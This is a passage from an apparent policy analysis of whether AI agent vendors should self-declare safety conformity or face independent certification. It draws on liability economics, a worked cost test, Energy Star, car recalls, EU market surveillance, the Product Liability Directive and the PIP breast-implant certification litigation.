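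Courts can compensate for a low chance of detection by awarding higher damages. Shavell shows in his survey that if an injurer pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, damages should equal the harm divided by q. If courts hold a vendor liable one time in four, it should pay four times the harm in those cases. Its expected payment then equals the harm it causes, which gives it the right incentive to prevent that harm.

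This remedy fails when the damage exceeds the vendor's assets. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), an injurer's expected payment after an accident is the chance of a lawsuit times the harm or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller. If a start-up has €2 million and its agent could do €50 million of damage, the owners can lose at most €2 million, so they will take about as much care as if that were the worst possible accident. With a 10% chance of detection, their expected penalty is at most €200,000, however large the fine. That is less than the €300,000 they would gain by lying.

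Nor is this only a problem for start-ups. Shavell notes that even a large firm can often do more harm than its assets would cover. He considers several remedies in the survey, and three of them suit agents:

- **Compulsory insurance.** Vendors with few assets tend not to buy full cover voluntarily, because they would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Compulsory cover restores the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe the vendor's precautions and price them. If it can't, cover makes carelessness cheaper. An insurer trying to price an agent's risk faces much the same measurement problems as a certifier.
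- **Liability for a richer party with some control.** A hospital that deploys the triage agent could be made to answer for its failures along with the vendor. It would then have a reason to demand evidence, or to refuse the agent.
- **Criminal liability.** The prospect of prison can influence a director who has little money to lose.

The deterrence condition also applies only to vendors who suspect that their claim is false, because a vendor who believes it has tested enough isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. Shavell extends his 1983 model to a similar case, in which a regulator knows something about the risk that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the danger, the threat of a lawsuit is even less effective at making them careful, and a rule set in advance can correct the mistake. Likewise, a certifier who has examined forty shopping agents may know of a checkout trick that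 a first-time vendor has never seen. However, the vendor usually knows far more about its own agent, so the certifier has this advantage only if it has real experience.

A certificate shouldn't normally release the vendor from liability. Shavell's model favours using advance rules and liability together unless liability is too weak to add anything to the rules or already works perfectly without them. The regulator can set a moderate standard for everyone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues for protecting firms that comply. When courts make errors, unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, so compliance with a safety standard should reduce penalties in some situations and rule out liability in others. That argument is good where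 the standard provides solid information about how risky a firm is, but agent vendors would often get legal protection by passing a test that nobody has validated.

### A cost test for certification

The six questions show which way the considerations point, but they don't show whether certification is worth its price. A rough test is to certify when

**b·s·L > C + D + (1 − b)·f·V.**

The left side is the loss the certifier can expect to prevent. The right side is the sum of the fee, the cost of delay and the expected cost of wrongly refusing a safe agent. The values below are hypothetical.

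| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Chance that the agent is unsafe | 10% |
| s | Share of unsafe agents that the certifier catches | 60% |
| L | Loss if an unsafe agent goes on sale | €10 million or €1 million |
| C + D | Certifier's fee plus the cost of delay | €200,000 |
| f | Share of safe agents that the certifier wrongly refuses | 5% |
| V | Value lost by refusing a safe agent | €1 million |

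If L is €10 million, the certifier prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × €10 million, or €600,000. The cost is €200,000 plus 0.9 × 0.05 × €1 million, or €245,000, so certification is worth it. If L is €1 million, the expected benefit drops to €60,000 but the cost stays the same, so the vendor's declaration is the better choice. The expected benefit equals the cost when L is about €4.1 million.

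Even when certification is clearly worth the money, many unsafe agents get through. If 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe, and the certifier passes 40 of those and 855 of the 900 safe ones, then 40 of the 895 certified agents are unsafe. Choosing a certified agent therefore cuts a buyer's risk of getting an unsafe one from 10% to about 4.5%. This is a real improvement, but a hospital still needs to supervise a certified triage agent.

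The result also depends on whose losses count. The vendor bears the fee, the delay and the loss from a wrongful refusal, while most of L may fall on strangers. A vendor that counts only its own losses will therefore certify too rarely. A regulator should count everyone's losses, but one that is blamed for accidents and not for delays may treat D and V as zero and require certification too often.

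There is some evidence that requiring certification has substantial costs. OECD's *Technical Barriers to Trade* examined trade after the EU introduced supplier's declarations in three sectors. Imports of telecommunications equipment and low-risk medical devices rose, but the results for machinery were ambiguous. The most striking increases were in imports from developing countries, which suggests that the old procedures had kept some sellers out. The study measured trade rather than accidents, so it can't show whether the declarations let in more unsafe products.

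### Where the cost test can mislead

The weakness is that hardly anyone knows b or s. Inspections have measured non-compliance rates for older kinds of product, but no comparable record exists for agents. The certifier's detection rate is rarely public either, as Kaur found for the laboratories' own test models.

The test is useful even without exact values. With the other figures unchanged and L at €10 million, certification pays if b times s exceeds about 2.5%. A regulator may not know whether 5% or 20% of agents are unsafe, but if a certifier catches half of them, certification pays in either case, though only just at 5%. With L at €1 million, b times s would have to reach roughly a quarter, which few people would find plausible for an ordinary shopping agent.

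A larger L doesn't by itself justify certification, because s tends to be lowest where L is highest. The worst failures are often rare, and tests are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose the water-utility agent could do €100 million of damage, but only through a fault so unusual that the certifier catches 1% of the agents that have it. The expected benefit is then 0.1 × 0.01 × €100 million, or €100,000, which is well below the cost of certification. The utility would do more good by spending the money on a physical limit on the dosing pump.

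A certificate can also change b and L, which the formula treats as fixed. Vendors might test less because they expect the certifier to find the faults. In the €10 million example, the whole benefit of certification disappears if this raises the share of unsafe agents from 10% to about 19%. Buyers might give a certified agent more permissions or stop reading its logs. If that raised the loss from an unsafe agent from €10 million to about €19 million, certification would again be no better than a declaration.

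The effect can also go the other way, because a vendor worried about failing the assessment may fix its agent before submitting it. If this cut the share of unsafe agents to 5%, the net gain from certification would rise from €355,000 to about €550,000, even though the certifier would catch half as many unsafe agents. A certifier that rarely refuses anyone could therefore be very effective or useless. Giving it agents with known flaws would show which.

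When the harm is a violation of someone's rights, L is the hardest quantity to estimate. Shavell illustrates the general difficulty with a family photo album that burns in a fire. A court can look up the price of a replacement car, but the album has no market price, and its value varies greatly from one family to another. He also notes that damages for a death tend to depend on lost future earnings, so they are low for children and elderly people. Basing L on typical court awards will carry these distortions into the choice between declaration and certification.

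This problem is acute for the CV-screening agent. If it ranks older applicants lower because of their age, each applicant's provable financial loss may be tiny, since most would not have got the job anyway. The formula would then favour a declaration, even though the applicants can't see the harm and didn't agree to it. One could raise L until the formula favours certification, but that would mean choosing L to fit a decision already made on other grounds.

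It seems better to leave such harms out of the cost calculation, because an applicant's right to fair treatment doesn't depend on the price of certification. A regulator can first decide how much evidence of non-discrimination an agent needs before anyone may use it, whatever the cost. The cost test can then help the regulator choose between ways of supplying that evidence. The drawback is that the decision takes two steps instead of a single calculation.

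## When self-declaration works and what must stand behind it

Even when self-declaration is appropriate, it is useful only if a named person is accountable for a specific product and someone else can examine the evidence.

### What a declaration should contain

The EU's 2008 decision on product rules includes a template for a declaration. The international standard ISO/IEC 17050 has one part on declarations and another on the documents that support them. The shopping agent's vendor could adapt the template and the standard as follows.

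| Part | What the vendor would write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Name, position, company, date | Nobody senior has to ask whether the claim is true |
| Product | Version 4.2, model release, tools, permissions | The vendor reuses an old result for a new version |
| Requirement | The full safety claim, with its threshold and expiry date | Readers imagine a stronger claim |
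| Standards and methods | Title and edition, and any clause the vendor skipped | Partial compliance looks complete |
| Test reports | Who tested, when, how many runs, how many failures | A hundred runs look like a hundred thousand |
| Technical file | Where the vendor keeps it, for how long, who may read it | The evidence disappears before anyone needs it |

NIST points out that regulators can strengthen a declaration by specifying who must sign it and requiring access to the records. A director who has to sign will probably want to see the test results first.

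The row on standards is the hardest to fill in for an agent because most of the detailed standards don't exist yet. A vendor that used its own test method should describe it in enough detail for a competitor to repeat the test. EU product law commonly requires manufacturers to keep the technical file for ten years, but if the agent runs on another company's model, that company may withdraw the model after one. Nobody could then rerun the tests, so the vendor needs to keep the complete log of every run as well as the summary.

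Publishing the whole file would be unwise if it describes attacks that work. The vendor can publish the counts and the method, and show the rest to regulators and serious buyers.

### A self-certification from start to finish

Autischer and colleagues' assessment of an emotion-recognition system shows what this work involves. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to detect the viewer's emotion from their face and changes the film accordingly. Nobody was maintaining the original software, so the researchers rebuilt it, assessed it against the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved it and assessed it again.

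The first version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and got about 54% right. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even split between four options gives 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the options, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39. The documentation had reported only the accuracy, which made the system sound mediocre but usable.

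They then enlarged the network, added a third set of photographs and labelled the images by gender, race and age group. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, while entropy fell to 0.53. The system passed on reliability and fairness, the two dimensions of the catalogue that they examined.

The exercise worked well for finding faults but is weaker as evidence for outsiders. The improved system comfortably passed the 60% accuracy threshold, but no outside standard sets 60% as sufficient. The researchers also changed the data along with the model, so the before-and-after results aren't directly comparable. And if the 79% confidence figure is an average over all the test images, the system has gone from underconfident to overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time. The paper presents this change only as an improvement.

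The fairness result has a similar weakness. Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was just under 8 percentage points, which the researchers judged acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%. The researchers accepted this because they could find no more training data and elderly people are not the installation's main audience, but they said other uses would require a fix. That is reasonable for an art installation, but a care home that wanted to buy the software would not learn of the problem from a one-line declaration that the system "meets fairness criteria".

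The exercise did not assess the catalogue's other four dimensions, which include data protection and security, because the researchers ran out of time. Some of these also carried medium risk. The exercise also could not establish compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no legal presumption of compliance, and even the Act's internal control procedure requires a quality management system and monitoring after release.

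Readers can see all of these weaknesses because the paper gives the numbers and the researchers published their code. Those who disagree with the 60% threshold can apply another one, which few commercial declarations allow.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. Until 2011 manufacturers largely vouched for their own products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested this arrangement for its report *Energy Star Program* (2010). GAO investigators submitted 20 fictitious products from four invented companies. The programme approved 15, rejected two and never responded about the other three.

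One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another, a "room air cleaner", was a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies found two of the fake firms on the list of Energy Star partners and contacted them about buying their products.

The investigation showed that hardly anyone was checking applications. GAO tested no real products, so it didn't show that the labelled fridges in shops were inefficient. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which helps run the programme, had recently tested 60 labelled products and found that 59 met the standard.

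Both results can be true because established manufacturers had brands to protect and competitors who could test their products in laboratories, while GAO's invented firms had nothing to lose. Many agent vendors are more like the invented firms because they are new, small and unknown to their customers.

From 2011 the EPA required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by a recognised body, with repeat tests on a share of models each year. This makes it much harder to get a label for a product that doesn't exist. If the inspector general's sample was representative, though, compliance among real products was already high, so the new requirements can't have raised it much. Checking that each company existed and occasionally buying one of its products might have stopped most of GAO's fictitious products for far less money.

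### Cars, recalls and radio equipment

American car makers also certify their own products, but much more stands behind their declarations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some new cars and tests them, investigates complaints and can order recalls. A foreign manufacturer must also appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, as NIST explains, so that victims can sue the manufacturer there.

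This system has let deadly faults through. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 over an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, about a decade after some of its engineers learned of the problem. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Recalls of Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal at the driver, eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States.

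Certification before sale might not have done better. Takata's propellant became dangerous after years of heat and humidity, so a test of a new car could easily have missed it. But an outside laboratory might have exposed the test data that Takata falsified. General Motors failed to report a known fault, and a certificate wouldn't have fixed that.

A vendor can update an agent much faster than a garage can replace an airbag, but the update may not fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and delivered the change over the internet. Four months later, after further crashes, the US auto safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. A regulator with the power to recall agents would also need the power to test the repaired version.

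The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the products it regulates by risk. Equipment that emits radio noise only as a by-product, such as a computer monitor, can generally go on sale with a supplier's declaration. Phones and other devices that transmit deliberately usually need certification. In 2017 the FCC replaced the two declaration procedures that NIST describes with a single one, and it no longer requires suppliers using that procedure to test at an accredited laboratory. In return, the supplier must name a responsible party located in the United States, keep its test records, and provide those records or a sample of the product on request.

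The FCC also treats self-declaration as a privilege. Since 2023 it has barred companies on its list of national-security risks, including Huawei, from using it for any equipment. Regulators of agents could similarly require certification from any vendor that has signed a false declaration. That would be cheaper than requiring it from everyone, although a dishonest vendor might set up a new company to avoid the requirement.

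### The certifiers' surveys

The most quoted evidence against self-declaration comes from surveys by the TIC Council, formerly IFIA, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies. These companies would profit if more products needed certificates, so the design of the surveys matters.

Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an article by a Norwegian certifier, summarises the 2022 survey. Researchers picked electrical goods at random from shops in seven EU countries, including both well-known and no-name brands. All had a CE marking but no sign of outside certification. A laboratory with no ties to the TIC Council tested 120 of them against the safety clauses of harmonised standards. Of these, 85 (71%) failed, and 28 (23%) had faults that could cause fires or permanent injury.

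The independent laboratory and the random choice of products are strengths. The 71% is less alarming than it sounds because the tests covered printed warnings as well as overheating and insulation. The 23% deserves more attention, but with only 120 products, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 32%, even assuming the shops and product types were typical.

The article also reports that dangerous faults have risen 6% since similar surveys between 2012 and 2017. If this means percentage points, the earlier rate was about 17%, which is at the edge of the new survey's margin of error. The increase could be due to chance or a different mix of products.

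A bigger problem is that the 2022 survey, as Nemko describes it, included no certified goods for comparison. The earlier IFIA surveys did, and reported dangerous failures in about 17% of self-declared products and under 1% of certified ones. But a manufacturer that pays for a voluntary certificate probably takes more care to begin with, and may charge more. To isolate the effect of certification, a survey would have to compare similar products at similar prices, or follow one type of product before and after a change in the rules.

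So the surveys are decent evidence that European shops stock many dangerous self-declared goods, but much weaker evidence of how many of those goods a certifier would have stopped.

### How few products anyone checks

A dangerous kettle can stay on sale because the authorities are unlikely to check it. In 2024, EU authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, or roughly 46,000 across the bloc. That was up from 82 per million in 2023, according to Ashton.

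Online shopping has made checking imported products much harder. Customs officers can inspect a container of 10,000 identical toasters as one consignment, but 10,000 parcels sent straight to customers could come from hundreds of sellers.

| Year | Low-value parcels entering the EU | Customs product checks per million imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.4 billion | 203 |
| 2023 | 2.4 billion | 124 |
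| 2024 | 4.6 billion | 82 |

Online orders make up 97% of customs declarations, so these figures suggest that officers carried out somewhat more checks in 2024 than in 2022 and still fell behind. There were 5.8 billion parcels in 2025, according to informal figures.

At 82 checks per million, an import has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being checked. If these checks were the only way to catch a false declaration, the penalty would have to exceed about 12,000 times the seller's gain to deter it. In practice, authorities catch more because they follow complaints and target suspicious goods. In spring 2025 they concentrated on toys and small electronics from four large online marketplaces. Ashton reports that 55% broke the rules and that 84% of those tested in a laboratory were dangerous. These rates describe goods that officials already suspected and shouldn't be applied to everything sold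 online.

Dangerous products can also still be on sale after authorities have identified them. In another 2025 check, authorities found 16 offers for products already on the EU's public list of dangerous goods. Six products reappeared after a large platform removed them.

Marketplaces do respond to some pressure. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) covers a check of nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products. The share of marketplaces that had registered with the EU's safety portal and named a contact for the authorities rose from 53% to 91% in a year, but 42% of the listings still lacked required safety details. Listings are harder to fix because they depend on thousands of sellers, while registration is a quick task that each marketplace does once.

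Agents don't pass through customs. An authority whose staff know how could test one remotely, thousands of times, without buying samples. But authorities may overlook many of the riskier agents. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, notes that authorities concentrate on consumer products, and most of the riskier agents, such as those for triage or water treatment, are sold to organisations.

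### What the European Product Act would change

The European Product Act is the Commission's name for three planned revisions, covering the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standard-setting. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt proposals for the first two in the third quarter of the year. According to Ashton, a group of member states wanted to combine those two and keep standard-setting separate.

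The Commission has proposed at least part of the package. Its proposal on standard-setting came in October, and the law firm MAAK Law also lists it as following the work programme. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported that a market-surveillance law was still in preparation on 10 September, and on 5 October the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband still called the reform of the wider framework forthcoming. None of this changes a vendor's duties yet, because Parliament and the Council must first agree on a text.

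The draft that Euronews described would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a fee to fund market surveillance and centralise enforcement. Marketplace liability would be the largest change, because EU law doesn't currently make a marketplace liable for goods that other companies sell on it, and the customs reform only lets it take on the importer's obligations voluntarily. If a store that sells agents had to pay for harm they caused, it would have good reason to ask for the technical file.

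Parliament also wants a digital product passport, an electronic record attached to each product, to replace the declaration of conformity, as it already does for toys. This could suit agents better than a signed PDF because the vendor could link each release to the test results for that release, and a buyer's software could block any version without them.

### Should more vendors assess themselves?

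Industry argues that wider self-assessment saves money and time. The vendor can use a laboratory it trusts close to its factory, and governments don't have to negotiate over whose certificates to recognise. The OECD's *Evaluating the Trade Effects of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* supports part of this, finding higher imports after the EU introduced declarations. It separated the effect of declarations from ordinary growth with a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries from factors such as their size and distance. In individual EU countries, the effect depended on the procedure that declarations had replaced. Dropping a slow, expensive approval should help trade more than dropping a light one, so the benefit for agents is hard to predict when few countries have any approval procedure to drop.

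Consumer groups point to the dangerous goods already on sale. In its checklist *Towards the EU Product Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for marketplace liability, stronger enforcement at EU level and more effective national authorities. In 2021 BEUC also criticised the draft AI Act for relying too heavily on companies assessing themselves. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, goes further and proposes replacing the system of harmonised standards with a permanent independent body inside the Commission.

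Industry groups share consumer groups' concern about weak enforcement. Mondaca Gherardelli (2026), writing for Orgalim, says that EU market surveillance is "still not working as it should", and both Orgalim and the employers' group BusinessEurope support an EU surveillance authority with a carefully limited role. Honest manufacturers want cheats caught because they lose sales to them. The industry groups disagree with consumer groups mainly about what to do while enforcement is weak.

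A certificate is much easier to check than a declaration. An official, or a marketplace's software, can look up a certificate number in a register within seconds, whereas exposing a false declaration may take weeks in a laboratory. Industry reasonably objects that a seller who prints a CE marking on an untested charger can print a false certificate number too, so a new certification rule would mostly burden companies that obey the law. The case for certification is therefore strong where products reach buyers through a few marketplaces that could be made to check the numbers. Where vendors sell directly to large organisations with technical staff, as with many agents, access to the test file seems more useful.

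### What agent vendors disclose

Most agent vendors publish too little for anyone to check their safety claims. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents and invited the developers to correct it. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

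This means that a small business can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one, although some of the other vendors may have tested their agents and shared the results privately with large customers. Nearly all of the agents also depended on models from a few developers, but a safety report on the model is a poor substitute for one on the agent because it can't cover tools that the agent's vendor added later, such as a payment tool.

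The index records what vendors had disclosed by the end of 2025, so some products may have improved since. But publishing the number of runs and failures takes very little effort once the tests are done, so a vendor that won't publish them either hasn't counted them or is unhappy with the results.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used ordinary consumer law against exaggerated claims about AI. It accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC also acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In an independent test, the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

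The closest case to an agent's safety claim comes from Texas. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure would take nearly 300,000 trials without a severe hallucination. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company settled in 2024 while denying wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it must either explain how it calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It is sensible to give vendors that advertise precise figures this choice between declaration and certification.

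These cases probably deter vendors less than the headlines suggest. A $193,000 payment is small beside the revenue of a successful agent, and the Texas settlement involved no fine. Enforcement can also soften when the government changes. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service.

A precise claim is much easier to disprove than "built with safety in mind", so a vendor that publishes a failure rate takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. Vendors will therefore disclose less unless regulators or large buyers require all of them to state a figure.

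### What the Product Liability Directive adds

A new EU Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by software a clearer route to compensation if the product was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive left it uncertain whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud, and exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

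It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Many harms that agents can cause are not on that list.

| Harm caused by a defective agent | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The triage agent tells a patient having a heart attack to stay at home | Yes |
| The water-utility agent adds too much chlorine and residents fall ill | Yes, although they never bought the agent |
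| The coding agent deletes its user's family photos | Yes |
| The coding agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data serve a professional purpose |
| The shopping agent makes an unconfirmed €60 charge | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The CV-screening agent marks down older applicants | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

Victims in the last three rows may have claims under contract, consumer or equality law, but they can't use the Directive's easier rules.

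Those rules matter most because they make it easier for a victim to prove a claim. If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It will also presume a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A vendor with complete logs can rebut these presumptions, so the technical file protects the vendor as well as the buyer.

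A vendor also stays responsible for what it controls after the sale. If a later update introduced the defect, or the vendor failed to supply an update needed for safety, it can't escape liability by arguing that the agent was safe on release. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so victims may also have a claim against the company that supplied the model.

Neither a declaration nor a certificate releases the vendor from any of this. The Directive also no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products. But it doesn't require vendors to carry insurance, so people harmed by a start-up's agent may win their case and still collect little of the compensation they are owed.

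## How independent certification has failed

When a vendor can't pay for the harm it has caused, victims turn to whoever vouched for the product. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) went into liquidation in 2010, two weeks after inspectors exposed its fraud. Women with its implants have since sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that had approved PIP's quality system for more than twelve years. Their lawsuits have produced an unusually detailed record of how a certifier can miss a dangerous product.

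### What PIP did

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991 and built it into the world's third-largest supplier of breast implants, according to AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013). In its file for the CE marking, the company declared that it used medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. From October 2002 it also used a cheap gel of its own that nobody had authorised for medical use. AFP reports that this gel went into 75% of the implants and saved PIP millions of euros.

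The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin gives rough figures of nearly a million PIP implants sold between 2001 and 2010 and 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. Claims Journal (2013) cites government estimates of more than 42,000 women with the implants in Britain, more than 30,000 in France and 25,000 in Brazil. More than half of the French women had their implants removed. By 2015, French health authorities had counted 7,500 women with problems such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation.

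### What TÜV Rheinland looked at

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to assess the quality system under which it designed, made and inspected its implants. From 2004, when implants moved into the EU's highest risk class for medical devices, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file. Together, these checks were close to module H1, one of the strictest procedures in EU product law.

The design file described the NuSil gel, but TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant to see what was in it. Its auditors carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the unauthorised gel before they arrived. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records.

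However, PIP didn't alter its records of genuine NuSil purchases. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, these purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. From November 2004, TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department during their audits. If they had asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered, they would have confirmed that the implants contained something else.

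An auditor could make the same comparison for an AI agent. Suppose the vendor of the triage agent declares that it runs on an expensive model, but a cheaper one answers most of the patients. The model supplier's invoices would then be too small for the number of patients. The vendor could falsify its technical file alone, but it would need the supplier's help to falsify both companies' accounts.

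The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after missing it for more than seven years. Plastic surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and inspectors who visited the factory on 16 and 17 March found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. Thirteen audits had missed this, but the inspectors had a reason to suspect the product.

### The Schmitt ruling

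Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), PIP was insolvent by then, so she claimed damages from TÜV Rheinland. The German courts asked the EU court what the 1993 directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

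Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports a court ruling that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the patients who receive the devices, but left national law to decide when they can claim damages.

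Evidence of fraud is often in records that a notified body has no general duty to examine. A certifier that never looks at the purchasing ledger won't find the evidence there that would oblige it to investigate.

French judges found a way round this. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) describes an October 2018 ruling in which the Cour de cassation reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw-material records, and should therefore have investigated further. That seems fair on the facts, but as a general rule it could leave a certifier that checked the records and missed the problem worse off in court than one that never asked for them. Anyone who commissions a certificate for an agent can avoid this by listing the records that the certifier has to examine.

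### Ten years of conflicting judgments in France

In 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. An appeal court reversed that judgment two years later. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to pay back their damages. The courts then changed their position several more times.

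| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable, in new cases brought by nearly 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashes the 2015 decision and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable, upholding the 2017 judgments |
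| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Negligence confirmed, damages sent to the Lyon appeal court |

In February 2021 the appeal court admitted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each. It rejected another 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The court held that a certifier of such risky products had to check where the raw materials came from. That check would have revealed the mismatch between gel and implants and led to surprise visits, which would have exposed the fraud.

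The Paris court also found negligence, but only during a set period (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). It awarded the women provisional sums of €3,000 or €6,000, depending on when they joined the case and what they asked for. The limit excluded several hundred others, including women from Colombia, Venezuela and England.

In 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of negligence final but quashed the awards. The appeal court in Aix had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for all the harm since April 2001, even though it found that the fraud started in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In parallel rulings the Cour de cassation also threw out the Paris court's time limit and a Versailles decision against more than 200 women living in Sweden. The Lyon court was left to decide which women the negligence had harmed, and TÜV Rheinland has pointed out that Lyon's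 judgments can also be appealed.

Courts have also continued to award individual payments. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to a statement from their lawyers cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them from Britain (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024), which is about the same average. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) lists two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 which accept that a certifier can be liable for inspections it should have made but did not.

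In France, a certifier can owe damages to people it has never met, even when the manufacturer deceived it. But the first final ruling on TÜV Rheinland's negligence came 13 years after the fraud was exposed, and a certifier deciding how many auditors to send this year has little reason to fear damages that far off.

### TÜV Rheinland's defence

Most courts outside France have sided with TÜV Rheinland. The company's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 decisions in its favour from 37 regional and higher regional courts in Germany, and dismissals of claims by courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain. Even in France, the criminal courts treated the company as a victim, and Mas received a four-year prison sentence for offences that included defrauding it.

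TÜV Rheinland argues that the rules required it to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. It also told the Cour de cassation that comparing gel purchases with implants was much harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to identify one gel among the many raw materials PIP bought for several types of implant, then account for existing stocks and cancelled orders. The company said this effort would have made sense only if something already looked wrong, and that nothing did. It cited a report by the French authorities that put the rupture rate for PIP's silicone implants at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers, with an increase only in late 2009. It also said the authorities didn't send incident reports to notified bodies.

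The argument about ruptures is good. If the figures are right, rupture statistics could not have alerted an auditor in 2004. The argument about gel is weaker. Leftover stock can explain a year of low gel purchases, but it would have to be very large to fill 20,000 implants, and one letter to NuSil would have settled the question.

TÜV Rheinland probably did roughly what the rules of the time required, but a more curious auditor would probably have caught PIP. Judges in two countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about liability from the same audits. Even if the certifier followed the rules, that is little comfort to a hospital or a patient, because the rules never required it to look inside the product.

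### A fictitious hip and a fruit net

PIP deceived its certifier with a factory full of real implants. Journalists later tested whether notified bodies would accept a product whose own documents showed it was dangerous.

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* made up an Asian manufacturer and a metal hip implant. They based the implant's design on hips that were no longer sold because they shed metal into patients' bodies and failed early. The reporters approached several notified bodies, and at least one was prepared to approve the design.

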